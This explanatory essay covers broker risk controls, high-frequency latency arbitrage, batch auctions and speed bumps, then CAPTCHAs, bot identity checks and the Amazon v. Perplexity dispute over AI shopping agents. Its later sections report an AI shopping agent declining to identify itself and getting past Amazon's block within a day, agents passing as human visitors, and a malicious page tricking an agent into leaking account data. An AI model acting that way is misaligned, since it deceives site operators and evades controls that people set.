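The SEC estimated that the Market Access Rule would cost 1,375 brokers about $114 million to set up and $113 million a year to maintain. Preventing one loss the size of Knight's every four years would cover that annual cost. Some firms put the cost at $1 million or more per broker each year. If that were true of all 1,375 brokers, the rule would have to prevent about three such losses a year to break even. The SEC replied that most brokers already had most of the necessary controls, so only a minority would face bills that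 high. The comparison is rough because part of Knight's loss went to the traders on the other side, and because a large broker's collapse could hurt firms that had no part in the error.

Critics also warned that checking every order would slow trading, reduce its volume and drive out some smaller firms. The SEC accepted that the rule could have all these effects but considered the added safety worth them. A common rule also keeps brokers from competing by skipping checks. The SEC feared that without one, careful brokers would have to offer naked access or lose customers to brokers that did.

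Some firms wanted exchanges, rather than brokers, to run the checks. The SEC let brokers use exchanges' tools but kept the brokers responsible. A single exchange can't see what a customer is doing on other exchanges, so a broker that relies on five exchanges to enforce a $1 million credit limit can set a $200,000 limit at each, but it can't raise the limit at one when the customer isn't using the others.

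## The race for speed in trading: speed bumps and batch auctions

Any delay from checking orders matters to fast traders, because exchanges fill equally priced orders on a first-come, first-served basis, and a few millionths of a second can decide who gets a trade. Serving the first to arrive was fair enough on a trading floor, where nobody could tell which of two shouts came a thousandth of a second earlier. An exchange's computer can detect that difference, and it processes messages one at a time, so one order always comes first.

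Small gains in speed are therefore worth a lot of money. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fiber-optic cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13. By 2013 microwave links had made the cable obsolete by cutting the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

### How a fast trader hits an outdated price

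Much of this spending goes on latency arbitrage, which means trading at a price that is out of date because prices have just moved in another market.

Suppose a fund that tracks the S&P 500 trades in New York, where a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares at $100.01. In Chicago, the price of futures on the same index jumps, which makes each share of the fund worth $100.06. Ten trading firms, including the market maker, learn this at the same instant and have equally fast equipment. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, and the other nine send orders to buy at $100.01. The cancellation has a one-in-ten chance of arriving first. Otherwise, the market maker sells the 1,000 shares for $50 less than they are worth.

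A faster connection would protect the market maker only until the other firms bought one too. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) therefore blames the design of the market rather than the behavior of the traders. It argues that ordinary investors pay for the race, because market makers recover their losses by widening the spread between their buying and selling prices.

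Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, sets out the model behind this claim. If every price jump is the same size, it simplifies to

investors' trades × *h* = price jumps × (*J* − *h*)

where *h* is half the spread and *J* is the size of a jump. The left side is what investors pay market makers. The right side is what fast traders can gain from outdated prices. It counts the whole gain, because a firm that acts as market maker also gives up its own chance to hit somebody else's outdated price.

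Suppose investors make 90 trades of one share each for every 10 jumps of 5 cents. Then *h* is half a cent and the spread is one cent. Investors pay 45 cents in total, all of which covers the cost of the race. If traders had no outdated prices to hit, competition between market makers in this model would reduce the spread to zero. Real spreads would not fall that far, because market makers also have to cover the risk of holding shares and of trading with people who know more than they do.

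### A prize that competition didn't shrink

Budish, Cramton and Shim tested the idea on two products that follow the S&P 500, the E-mini futures in Chicago and the largest index fund in New York. The two prices moved together almost perfectly over an hour or even a minute, but hardly at all over very short periods. In 2011, according to Budish and colleagues' 2013 draft, the median correlation between their price changes was 0.09 over 10 milliseconds and 0.007 over one millisecond, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no connection. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between the two cities, which explains some of the gap, but the one-millisecond correlation was still close to zero after allowing for that delay.

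Each gap between the two prices was a chance to buy one product and sell the other at a profit. The draft counted about a thousand such chances a day, worth around $75 million a year, or roughly $300 each.

Competition between trading firms mostly changed who collected the profit, rather than eroding it as competition normally does. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility. Firms had to keep spending on speed to compete for these profits.

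### How a frequent batch auction works

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held perhaps every tenth of a second. Their 2013 draft had suggested holding them every second.

1. The exchange collects orders during the interval without showing them to other traders, who can still change or cancel their own.
2. When the interval ends, it adds up how many shares buyers would take and sellers would give up at each price.
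3. It finds the price at which the two quantities match, and everyone who trades does so at that price.
4. It publishes the result and the unfilled orders, which stay in the book for the next auction unless their owners cancel them.

The market maker from the earlier example would now usually have time to cancel. A firm that is one millisecond faster gains an advantage only if the news arrives in the last millisecond or so before the auction, when the fast firm can still react and the slow one can't. If auctions run every tenth of a second, about 1% of news arrives in that window.

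Suppose the jump in Chicago comes at exactly that moment, so the outdated offer of 1,000 shares at $100.01 is still there. Three fast firms each want all 1,000. Firm A bids $100.05, firm B bids $100.04 and firm C bids $100.03.

| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares the market maker would sell |
|---|---|---|
| $100.01 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| $100.03 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| $100.04 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
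| $100.05 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $100.06 | 0 | 1,000 |

The quantities match at $100.05, so firm A buys the shares at that price. The market maker loses $10 instead of $50, and stronger competition would push the loss closer to zero. The order in which the bids arrived makes no difference. The daily batches in the appointment experiment removed the advantage of speed in the same way, but they chose winners by lottery instead of by price.

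The 2013 draft also suggested that batch auctions would make markets more stable, because programs would have a fixed time to process the latest prices and firms would have less reason to skip error checks for speed. This is plausible, but the model doesn't test it.

### Counting the races in London

For years researchers couldn't measure latency arbitrage across a whole market, because standard trading data record only the orders that changed the order book, so they don't show who lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by using the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get the data, which contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover all the shares in the FTSE 350 index of large British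 companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

In this study, a race meant that at least two participants tried to trade at or cancel the same outdated price at almost the same time, and that at least one succeeded and one failed. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The most common winning margin was between 5 and 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the message that arrived second won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

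Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares. A looser definition, which allowed up to 3 milliseconds between messages, raised this to 44%. Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the buying and selling at outdated prices but had posted only 42% of the orders filled in those trades, so money flowed mostly from everyone else to them.

The average race was worth only about £2, and one in five had lost money a second later. But there were so many races that their profits came to about 0.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of trades outside races, or about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Investors paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

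"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that speed races cost investors about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for the worldwide figure. The British estimate uses direct measurements, but the worldwide one assumes that race profits depend on volume and volatility elsewhere as they did in London, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. Ordinary savers would hardly notice a cost this small, but a pension fund that trades billions would.

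### Speed bumps

Some exchanges have kept continuous trading and added a delay. The best known is IEX, a US exchange that sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of fiber-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds.

Delaying everyone equally doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the market maker's cancellation is delayed as long as the orders it has to beat. But prices from other exchanges reach IEX's software without passing through the coil, so it can detect that a price is changing and move a customer's order before the fast trader's message arrives. The 350-microsecond delay is at least 35 times the usual winning margin in London, which gives the software plenty of time.

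IEX has extended this system to options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a set price. A market maker may quote hundreds of options on the same company, and one move in the share price can make all those quotes outdated at once. The SEC approved the new options exchange in September 2025. According to Global Trading's *IEX*, the exchange combines the 350-microsecond delay with a tool that can cancel or reprice outdated quotes.

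Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the SEC's approval of IEX Options. It had lost a similar case in 2022 over an IEX order type for shares. Its lawyer argued that the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants," according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). The company told Global Trading in *SEC approves IEX Options launch* (2025) that canceling quotes took money from millions of investors to benefit IEX and a few market makers.

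This complaint has some merit. An investor might try to buy at a displayed price only for the exchange to withdraw it. How often that happens to someone who isn't racing depends on how accurately the software times the withdrawals.

The court ruled against Citadel in May 2026, which cleared IEX to open the exchange later in the year. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026) reports that the judges found substantial evidence that latency arbitrage harms the options market and that IEX's software targets it accurately. Under the substantial evidence standard, courts defer heavily to the agency, so the ruling shows that the SEC's view was reasonable, but economists can still disagree with it. The court also cited investor losses of roughly $5 billion a year, according to InvestmentNews' *Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options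 trading speedbump*. That figure matches the London study's worldwide estimate, so it probably isn't separate evidence.

Other exchanges have tried or proposed asymmetric delays, which hold up orders that would trade immediately but let cancellations through at once. In 2019 US regulators let ICE Futures add a three-millisecond delay of this kind to gold and silver futures. The next year the SEC rejected a four-millisecond version for shares on Cboe's EDGA exchange, because Cboe hadn't shown that the delay would be fair to traders.

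An asymmetric delay gives market makers a few milliseconds to back out of any trade, including one with an ordinary investor. Toronto's Alpha exchange introduced such a delay in 2015. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that market makers there used it to avoid unfavorable trades, and that trading costs rose across the Canadian market. Market makers who can back out may post attractive prices that other people can't rely on.

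### Taiwan gives up its auctions

The closest thing to a real test of batch auctions comes from Taiwan, which moved from them to continuous trading. Its stock exchange, the world's 15th largest, used to hold auctions throughout the trading day. Between 2010 and 2014, it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that this made the market work better overall. The exchange switched to continuous trading on March 23, 2020. According to the Taipei Times, it expected the change to be more efficient and to give traders information before they traded as well as afterward.

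*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares shares in Taiwan's 100 largest companies with similar Korean shares before and after the switch. The main comparison leaves out February through April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting both markets.

They found that prices moved against market makers 36% more after each trade, as the theory of outdated prices predicts. Market makers' other costs and profits fell by 11%, perhaps because they could now resell shares at any moment instead of waiting for the next auction. This only partly offset the first effect, and the spread investors actually paid rose by 5.1%. The increase was in heavily traded shares, while the two effects canceled out in the least traded ones. Trading volume also rose, and measures of how quickly prices absorbed information gave mixed results.

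Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same switch. It used Hong Kong for comparison and reported 15% more trading, 18% less volatility and more than twice as many shares on offer near the market price.

Some of these figures are weaker than they look. Volume rose 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong, a gap of 15 percentage points, but Taiwan's volume was only about 8% higher than it would have been with Hong Kong's growth. Volatility fell by 5.5% in Taiwan and rose by 12.5% in Hong Kong. Citadel Securities added the two changes, which gives 18 percentage points, but comparing them as ratios gives a relative fall of about 16%. Citadel Securities also used short-term volatility as a stand-in for the spread, and its data include the start of the pandemic.

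The finding about shares on offer is harder to dismiss. Indriawan and colleagues found slightly fewer shares at the best price, while Citadel Securities counted shares at the five best prices, so both could be right. A large investor may care more about the second measure. Indriawan and colleagues have better evidence on the cost of an ordinary trade, because they matched individual companies and avoided the worst of the pandemic. But they had to estimate the spread under auctions from unfilled orders, since an auction has no spread in the usual sense.

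Neither study tested the auction that Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed, which would be 50 times as frequent as Taiwan's. Theory doesn't settle which interval is best. Haas's *Beyond the Frequency Wall* models a market in which very frequent auctions don't necessarily help, because too little public news arrives between them to correct outdated quotes. In this model, longer intervals help until impatient traders start to stay away.

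Europe has auctions lasting less than a second, but they run alongside continuous markets. In *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints*, Zhang and Ibikunle (2021) linked the auctions to smaller losses for market makers. But most of the growth in these auctions followed new limits on trading away from public exchanges. Together, the limits and auctions raised trading costs and made prices less accurate.

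### The case for fast trading

One argument for speed is that market makers who can update their prices quickly take less risk when they post them, so they can offer a narrower spread and more shares. Another is that fast traders bring prices into line across markets. When futures jump in Chicago, somebody has to trade the fund in New York before its price reflects the news, and the first to do so makes the price more accurate for the next buyer.

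Trading became much cheaper as computers replaced people. Aquilina and colleagues accept this, but note that most of the improvement came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The fall in costs is therefore good evidence that automation helped, but weaker evidence that the race that followed did, when firms went from competing over milliseconds to microseconds.

Later experiments have linked narrower spreads both to faster trading systems and to disruptions of high-speed trading. Indriawan and colleagues cite research in which spreads fell by 2% in Sweden when market makers could place faster connections at the exchange, and by 10% in Japan after an upgrade to the exchange's systems. They also cite a US study in which spreads fell by 2.6% when rain disrupted some firms' latency arbitrage by interfering with the microwave links between Chicago and New York.

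These results are compatible if the effect of speed depends on who gets faster. Speed helps investors when it lets market makers manage their risks, but hurts investors when it lets other firms trade against market makers' outdated prices. Exchanges with continuous trading sell the same fast connections to both kinds of firm.

The benefit of more accurate prices also depends on the timescale. Budish points out that a company publishes its earnings about once every 8 billion milliseconds. It is hard to see what decision outside the trading industry would improve if prices became accurate three milliseconds sooner.

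### Why exchanges kept continuous trading

If batch auctions would save investors money, an exchange could presumably win business by offering them. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019) studies why this hasn't happened.

US exchanges compete so hard on trading fees that they earn only about $0.0001 per share from each side of a trade. They make far more by selling speed, including faster data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. Budish puts this income at more than $1 billion a year. To earn that much from trading fees, the exchanges would have to handle 5 trillion shares a year, more than the whole US market would trade in a year even at the unusually high rate of March 2020.

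In the model, the first exchange to adopt batch auctions would attract traders and make money. But others could quickly copy it, and competition would drive fees back toward zero. Traders would also no longer pay much for speed, so all the exchanges would end up worse off than before. Each exchange therefore has a reason not to adopt batch auctions first. Exchanges also charge by volume, and continuous trading brings in more volume, as it did in Taiwan.

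In 2021 Cboe got permission to hold periodic auctions for US shares, but only on one of its smaller exchanges and alongside continuous trading. Budish thinks a regulator might not need to require batch auctions everywhere, because getting one exchange to start them could be enough. That exchange would still need a subsidy, or some protection against being copied, to make the change worthwhile.

The SEC may soon change the rules the model depends on. Rule 611 stops exchanges from ignoring better prices that their rivals display. Gayed (2026) reports in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* that a senior SEC official said in October the agency would probably drop the rule in the first quarter of 2027, and that the agency is also reviewing trading fees and payments for market data.

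Dropping the order protection rule could help or hurt batch auctions. Without the rule, brokers could ignore a new exchange's better prices, making it harder for the exchange to attract orders. But the rule assumes that traders can trade at quoted prices immediately, and in *Implementation Details for Frequent Batch Auctions*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2014) had to modify their design to fit it. The review of data payments may matter more, since it could reduce what exchanges earn from the current system.

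Companies other than exchanges also sell a head start. In July 2026 the company that owns Truth Social, President Trump's social network, announced a paid feed that delivers posts from its ten most influential accounts faster than ordinary notifications do, according to Techdirt's *high frequency trading* page. If the head start lasted several seconds, batch auctions held every tenth of a second would offer little protection, because subscribers could trade in dozens of them before anyone else had read the post.

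## Telling people from software: CAPTCHAs, identity checks and AI shopping agents

Stock exchanges accept that software does most of the trading, but many websites would rather have only human visitors. They first enforced a "humans only" rule with puzzles and later with identity checks, and some now defend it in court against AI agents that shop with a customer's permission.

### How CAPTCHAs lost their purpose

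In 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran a poll on which American university had the best graduate program in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their own university thousands of times, and students at MIT wrote one that did the same for MIT. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, and no other university reached 1,000.

Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues used this poll in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003) to explain why websites needed an automatic test for human visitors. A computer had to be able to generate and grade the test, and most people had to pass it, but no existing program could. Reading distorted letters met those conditions at the time. The idea came from cryptography, where a code stays secure as long as nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem efficiently. Von Ahn and colleagues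 relied on an unsolved problem in AI instead. They thought the test would be useful even if it was beaten, because a program that could pass it would be an advance in AI. Programs did later pass it, which was an advance in AI but did not help the websites.

Bot operators could get past CAPTCHAs without better software by paying people to solve them. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Marti Motoyama, Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought solutions from services that pass each puzzle to a worker, usually in a low-wage country. Prices were as low as $1 per thousand puzzles, and some workers earned 50 cents per thousand. Motoyama and colleagues argued that a site should judge a CAPTCHA by whether the price of solving it exceeds the value of what it protects.

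At $1 per thousand, a CAPTCHA solution costs a tenth of a cent. Storm's pharmacy spam earned about 0.0008 cents a message, so solving a CAPTCHA for every message would have cost 125 times what the message brought in. But free email services usually ask for a CAPTCHA when someone opens an account, and an account that sends more than 125 messages would cover the cost. A ticket reseller who makes $17 a ticket would hardly notice it. A CAPTCHA is therefore a very small fee for spammers and resellers, and honest visitors have to spend time solving it.

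Software then caught up with people. In 2014 Google reported that its own system could read the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Andrew Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with other researchers' published figures for software. People needed 9 to 15 seconds for distorted text and got 50% to 84% right. On the picture puzzles of hCaptcha, a widely used service, people were right 71% to 81% of the time and software 98%. The software was tested under different conditions, so small differences mean little, but these are large. In 2024 Andreas Plesner and colleagues built a program that solved every picture puzzle they received from Google's reCAPTCHA.

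Suppose 900 people and 100 bots visit a site that uses a test people pass 76% of the time and bots pass 98% of the time. On the first attempt, the test turns away 216 people and two bots, so the share of bots rises from 10% of visitors to 12.5% of those who get through.

Real sites do better than this because many bots are too simple to attempt the puzzle, and those are still worth stopping. AI agents are harder to stop, and in 2026 passing a CAPTCHA is weak evidence that a visitor is human. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an arms race in which each new barrier is soon bypassed. Sites used to recognize bots by their inhuman speed or unusual browsers. An agent can now operate an ordinary browser, sometimes one in which the user has already logged in, and can avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that gave earlier bots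 away.

### What the replacements reveal

Sites have added other checks, which mostly work by learning more about the visitor.

| Check | What it tries to establish | What the visitor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior score | This visitor acts like a person | Data on the device, cookies and behavior |
| Phone number | This visitor can receive a text message | A number that can link accounts on different sites |
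| Identity document | This visitor is a particular person | Name, date of birth and often a photograph |
| Personhood credential | This visitor is one real person | Identity to the issuer, but almost nothing to the site |
| Signed request | This visitor is a certain company's agent | The company's name, though not necessarily the user's |

Behavioral scoring is the check visitors are least likely to notice. Since 2018 Google has offered a version of reCAPTCHA that shows no puzzle and rates each visit from 0 to 1, and the site decides what to do with low scores. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers a similar tool, Turnstile, for free. Visitors who look typical get better scores, so people who delete their cookies or use privacy software may have more trouble than an agent running in a customer's everyday browser.

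A phone check costs more to defeat than a CAPTCHA, but often not much more. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge put the average price of text-message verification for a fake account at 26 cents in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. Neither price would have kept fake entries out of the sneaker draw described earlier, because each entry was worth $5.

Document checks are stronger, as Ticketmaster allegedly found in 2021, but someone has to handle the documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. Document checks also give a site far more information than it needs if it is only checking whether a visitor already has an account, and anyone who breaks into its records may get that information too.

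*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, proposes a way to prove that an account belongs to one real person without revealing that person's name.

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from it. The applicant stores the credential on a phone.
2. When the person opens an account, the phone sends a cryptographic proof that it holds a valid credential, without showing which one.
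3. The phone also sends a code calculated from the credential and the site's name. The same credential always produces the same code at that site, so the site can refuse a second account.
4. Other sites receive different codes, which they can't match with each other or trace back to the person, even with the issuer's help.

This would help most with rules that only work if each account belongs to a different person. But people can sell or lend their credentials, so it would not stop a reseller who hires students to buy tickets.

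Issuers would also gain a lot of power, since somebody who couldn't get a credential might lose access to much of the internet. The best-known attempt at something similar is World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. It scans people's irises to make sure nobody enrolls twice. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans there, at least temporarily.

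A personhood credential shows that an account belongs to a person, but not whether that person or software is using it. Someone could get a credential and then hand all their shopping to an agent. The credential is therefore enough for a site that only wants to limit each person to one entry, but not for a site that wants to keep software out.

### Agents that sign their requests

For decades, well-behaved bots have identified themselves through the user-agent string, a line of text that accompanies each request to a website and names the program that sent it. However, a program can send a false name. Sites also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages bots should not visit, but compliance is voluntary.

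Engineers at Cloudflare and other companies are developing Web Bot Auth, a standard that makes an agent's name hard to fake. It works much like DKIM, the signature check for email. The agent signs each request, and the website checks the signature against a key that the agent's company publishes on its domain. The site can then give that company's agents their own rules, such as a rate limit. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and Amazon's cloud division added signing to a browser it rents to agent developers.

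A signature identifies the company running the agent but not the customer it is working for. One customer could use a hundred correctly signed agents, so a ticket seller would still need another way to count buyers.

Email providers could insist on authentication because nearly all mail passes through servers whose operators can set it up. Google can refuse an unsigned newsletter without harming any reader who uses Gmail normally. A store can't refuse all unsigned visits, because its human customers don't sign theirs. An agent that expects a site to exclude it can therefore leave off the signature and try to pass as a human customer. Signing will probably become common among agents only where it gets them better access than staying unsigned.

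### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI search company Perplexity released a browser called Comet in 2025. Its optional Assistant can search Amazon, compare products and place an order inside a customer's account. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The customer's browser carries them out, so every request reaches Amazon from the customer's machine.

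Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that about a year before the lawsuit, Perplexity had agreed to a request to stop using its agents on Amazon, but started again with Comet.

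Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it (PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Amazon complained twice to Perplexity's chief executive that September. In November it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the anti-hacking law that prosecutors had used against Wiseguy Tickets, and a similar California law.

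The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. To sue, a company must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Customers had let the Assistant use their accounts, but Amazon had not given it permission. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ruled that Amazon would probably win, though she considered it a close question, and barred the Assistant from customers' accounts while the case continued. The appeals court put the order on hold eight days later, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

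On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction. It found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, and therefore didn't decide whose permission counts. The law punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the court considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," however advanced it might be. Perplexity's servers exchanged messages only with the customer's computer, so it was the customer who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

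The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so if Perplexity had broken it, customers who used an AI browser to shop might have committed a crime by helping.

The court also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, which is mostly a risk to the customer who chose to use it. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

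### A narrow ruling

The judges were assessing Amazon's chances on an early record, under two laws and for one product, and they stressed that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The result could differ for a more independent agent, or for a developer whose own servers contact the store.

The court had to distinguish an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social media accounts. Users had given permission in that case too, but Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the new decision as much better than the lower court's. In comments on the same page, law professor Eric Goldman pointed out that courts will now have to examine exactly what each developer does for its users, and that the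 line at which the developer becomes responsible is "undefined and currently invisible."

The route a request takes is an odd basis for such a distinction. An agent on the developer's servers can click the same buttons in the same account as one on the customer's laptop. It can also sign its requests easily, since they all come from one company, so the store can identify it. Yet the server-based design carries more legal risk than Comet's, which sends unlabeled traffic through the customer's browser. Developers who want to avoid liability under anti-hacking law now have a reason to choose the design that is harder for stores to recognize.

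The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. Contract law can matter a great deal in these disputes. The data company hiQ Labs defeated LinkedIn's anti-hacking argument over the copying of public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray reports that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

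Amazon might find it harder to bring a contract claim against Perplexity for what its users do, because it was the users who agreed to Amazon's conditions. Amazon could sue or suspend those customers, but few stores want to punish people for buying things. It could also argue that Perplexity wrongly interferes with its contracts with customers, but it might struggle to prove a large loss, since it still makes the sale when the Assistant buys something.

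Amazon asked for a rehearing and lost again on September 10. Later that month it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The accusation is unproven, but if Perplexity gave the judges a wrong description of how Comet works, the ruling could lose its factual basis.

At the same time, Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop were told that an unauthorized agent had violated the conditions they had accepted. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. The Ninth Circuit's decision doesn't prevent this. It only made it harder to accuse a developer of hacking when its agent gets in through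 a customer's browser, and didn't require Amazon to admit anyone.

### The case for keeping agents out

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It says Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and collects data from their accounts. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage and can't see them.

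The delivery comparison is partly apt, because an app with millions of users can change a restaurant's business in ways that one customer can't. But an agent that buys a single item for its user also resembles a person shopping for a friend, and stores don't usually ask whether customers are buying for someone else.

Security is a stronger reason for caution. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon warned of "rogue actions and unintended consequences" from agents inside secure systems (MLex (2026)). Customers can usually return a mistaken purchase, but a malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing account data, which is harder to undo. The store may then have to handle the customer's complaint and the refund, even though it didn't choose the agent or its safeguards.

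Agents also increase traffic. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If 5% of a store's shoppers switched to such agents, total traffic would nearly double. Pattison and colleagues add that most automated load still comes from programs that collect training data for AI models, and that their proposal would not protect those programs.

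Amazon also has commercial reasons to object, which it mentions less often. It sells tens of billions of dollars of advertising a year, which customers may never see if an agent shops for them. It also has its own shopping assistants, including Rufus and Buy For Me, which lets customers buy from other brands through Amazon's app (Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025)). These interests make it hard to tell how much of its objection concerns safety.

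### The case for letting users delegate

Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* summarizes Perplexity's position as that an agent has the same permissions as its user. EFF, which supported the company in court, likewise argued that the user operates the tool. For someone who can't see a screen well or use a mouse, an agent may be the easiest way to shop. It can also compare prices without getting tired, which a store that profits from impulse purchases might not want.

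Pattison and colleagues generalize this argument into three principles. *Delegation* means that people who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent they have authorized. *Transparency* means that agents should identify themselves and the people they act for, and platforms should disclose which agents they block and why. If a person could have visited anonymously, the agent would only have to show that somebody had authorized it.

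The last principle, *proportional restriction*, uses a test from constitutional law. A restriction must serve its stated aim, be the mildest measure that would achieve it, and do no more harm than good. Legitimate aims include limiting server load, preventing fraud and protecting other people's privacy. Some spaces, such as support groups, might exclude agents to remain places for people. Protecting a platform from competition would not count as a legitimate aim, and protecting its advertising revenue might not either, since people are already allowed to use ad blockers.

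Under this test, a store worried about traffic would have to try a rate limit before a ban. If it worried about passwords, it could offer agents a separate login that has a spending limit and that the customer can cancel. Amazon's blanket block would probably fail. Perplexity's conduct also falls short, because a store can't apply anything milder than a ban to an agent that hides what it is.

Pattison and colleagues anticipate the objection that platforms can forbid customers from sharing an account with another person, so they should be able to forbid sharing it with an agent. They reply that another person might otherwise have paid for an account, whereas an agent would never have been a customer. This reply works well for a newspaper subscription but is less convincing where the user's own demand changes.

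Suppose a store promises to refund the difference if a price falls within 30 days of purchase. Of a million orders, 100,000 qualify for an average refund of $5, but only 4% of those customers notice and claim, so the promise costs the store $20,000. If AI agents claim for everyone who qualifies, it costs $500,000. The customers were already entitled to these refunds, and the agents do only what customers allow, but the store could afford the promise only because the inconvenience of claiming kept most customers from doing it.

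A permission under a human-scaled rule is often not the same when an agent uses it instead of a person, and the delegation principle doesn't account for this. That doesn't make banning agents the right answer. The store can offer a smaller refund, or drop the refund promise and lower its prices, which might leave customers who never had time to claim refunds better off. But platforms will need to be free to change such offers, and some of the changes will look like retaliation against agents.

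### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026. The bill would create a federal right of delegation, allowing users to authorize an agent to shop, post or manage settings for them on covered platforms "on the same terms as a user." The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate agents that act for consumers.

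Those platforms would have to provide an interface for authorized agents on fair and nondiscriminatory terms, and could not favor their own agents. They could still demand security measures and cut off a dangerous agent, but would have to report refusals to the FTC.

Companies that provide agents would have to register with the FTC and accept duties like those of a trustee. They would have to follow the user's instructions, avoid conflicts of interest, protect data and keep auditable records. They could not use customers' data for advertising. The FTC could end a company's access by removing it from the register.

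The bill would give agents a right of access in return for identifying themselves. Neither Web Bot Auth nor the Ninth Circuit offers them anything in return, so an agent that signs its requests today may only make itself easier to block.

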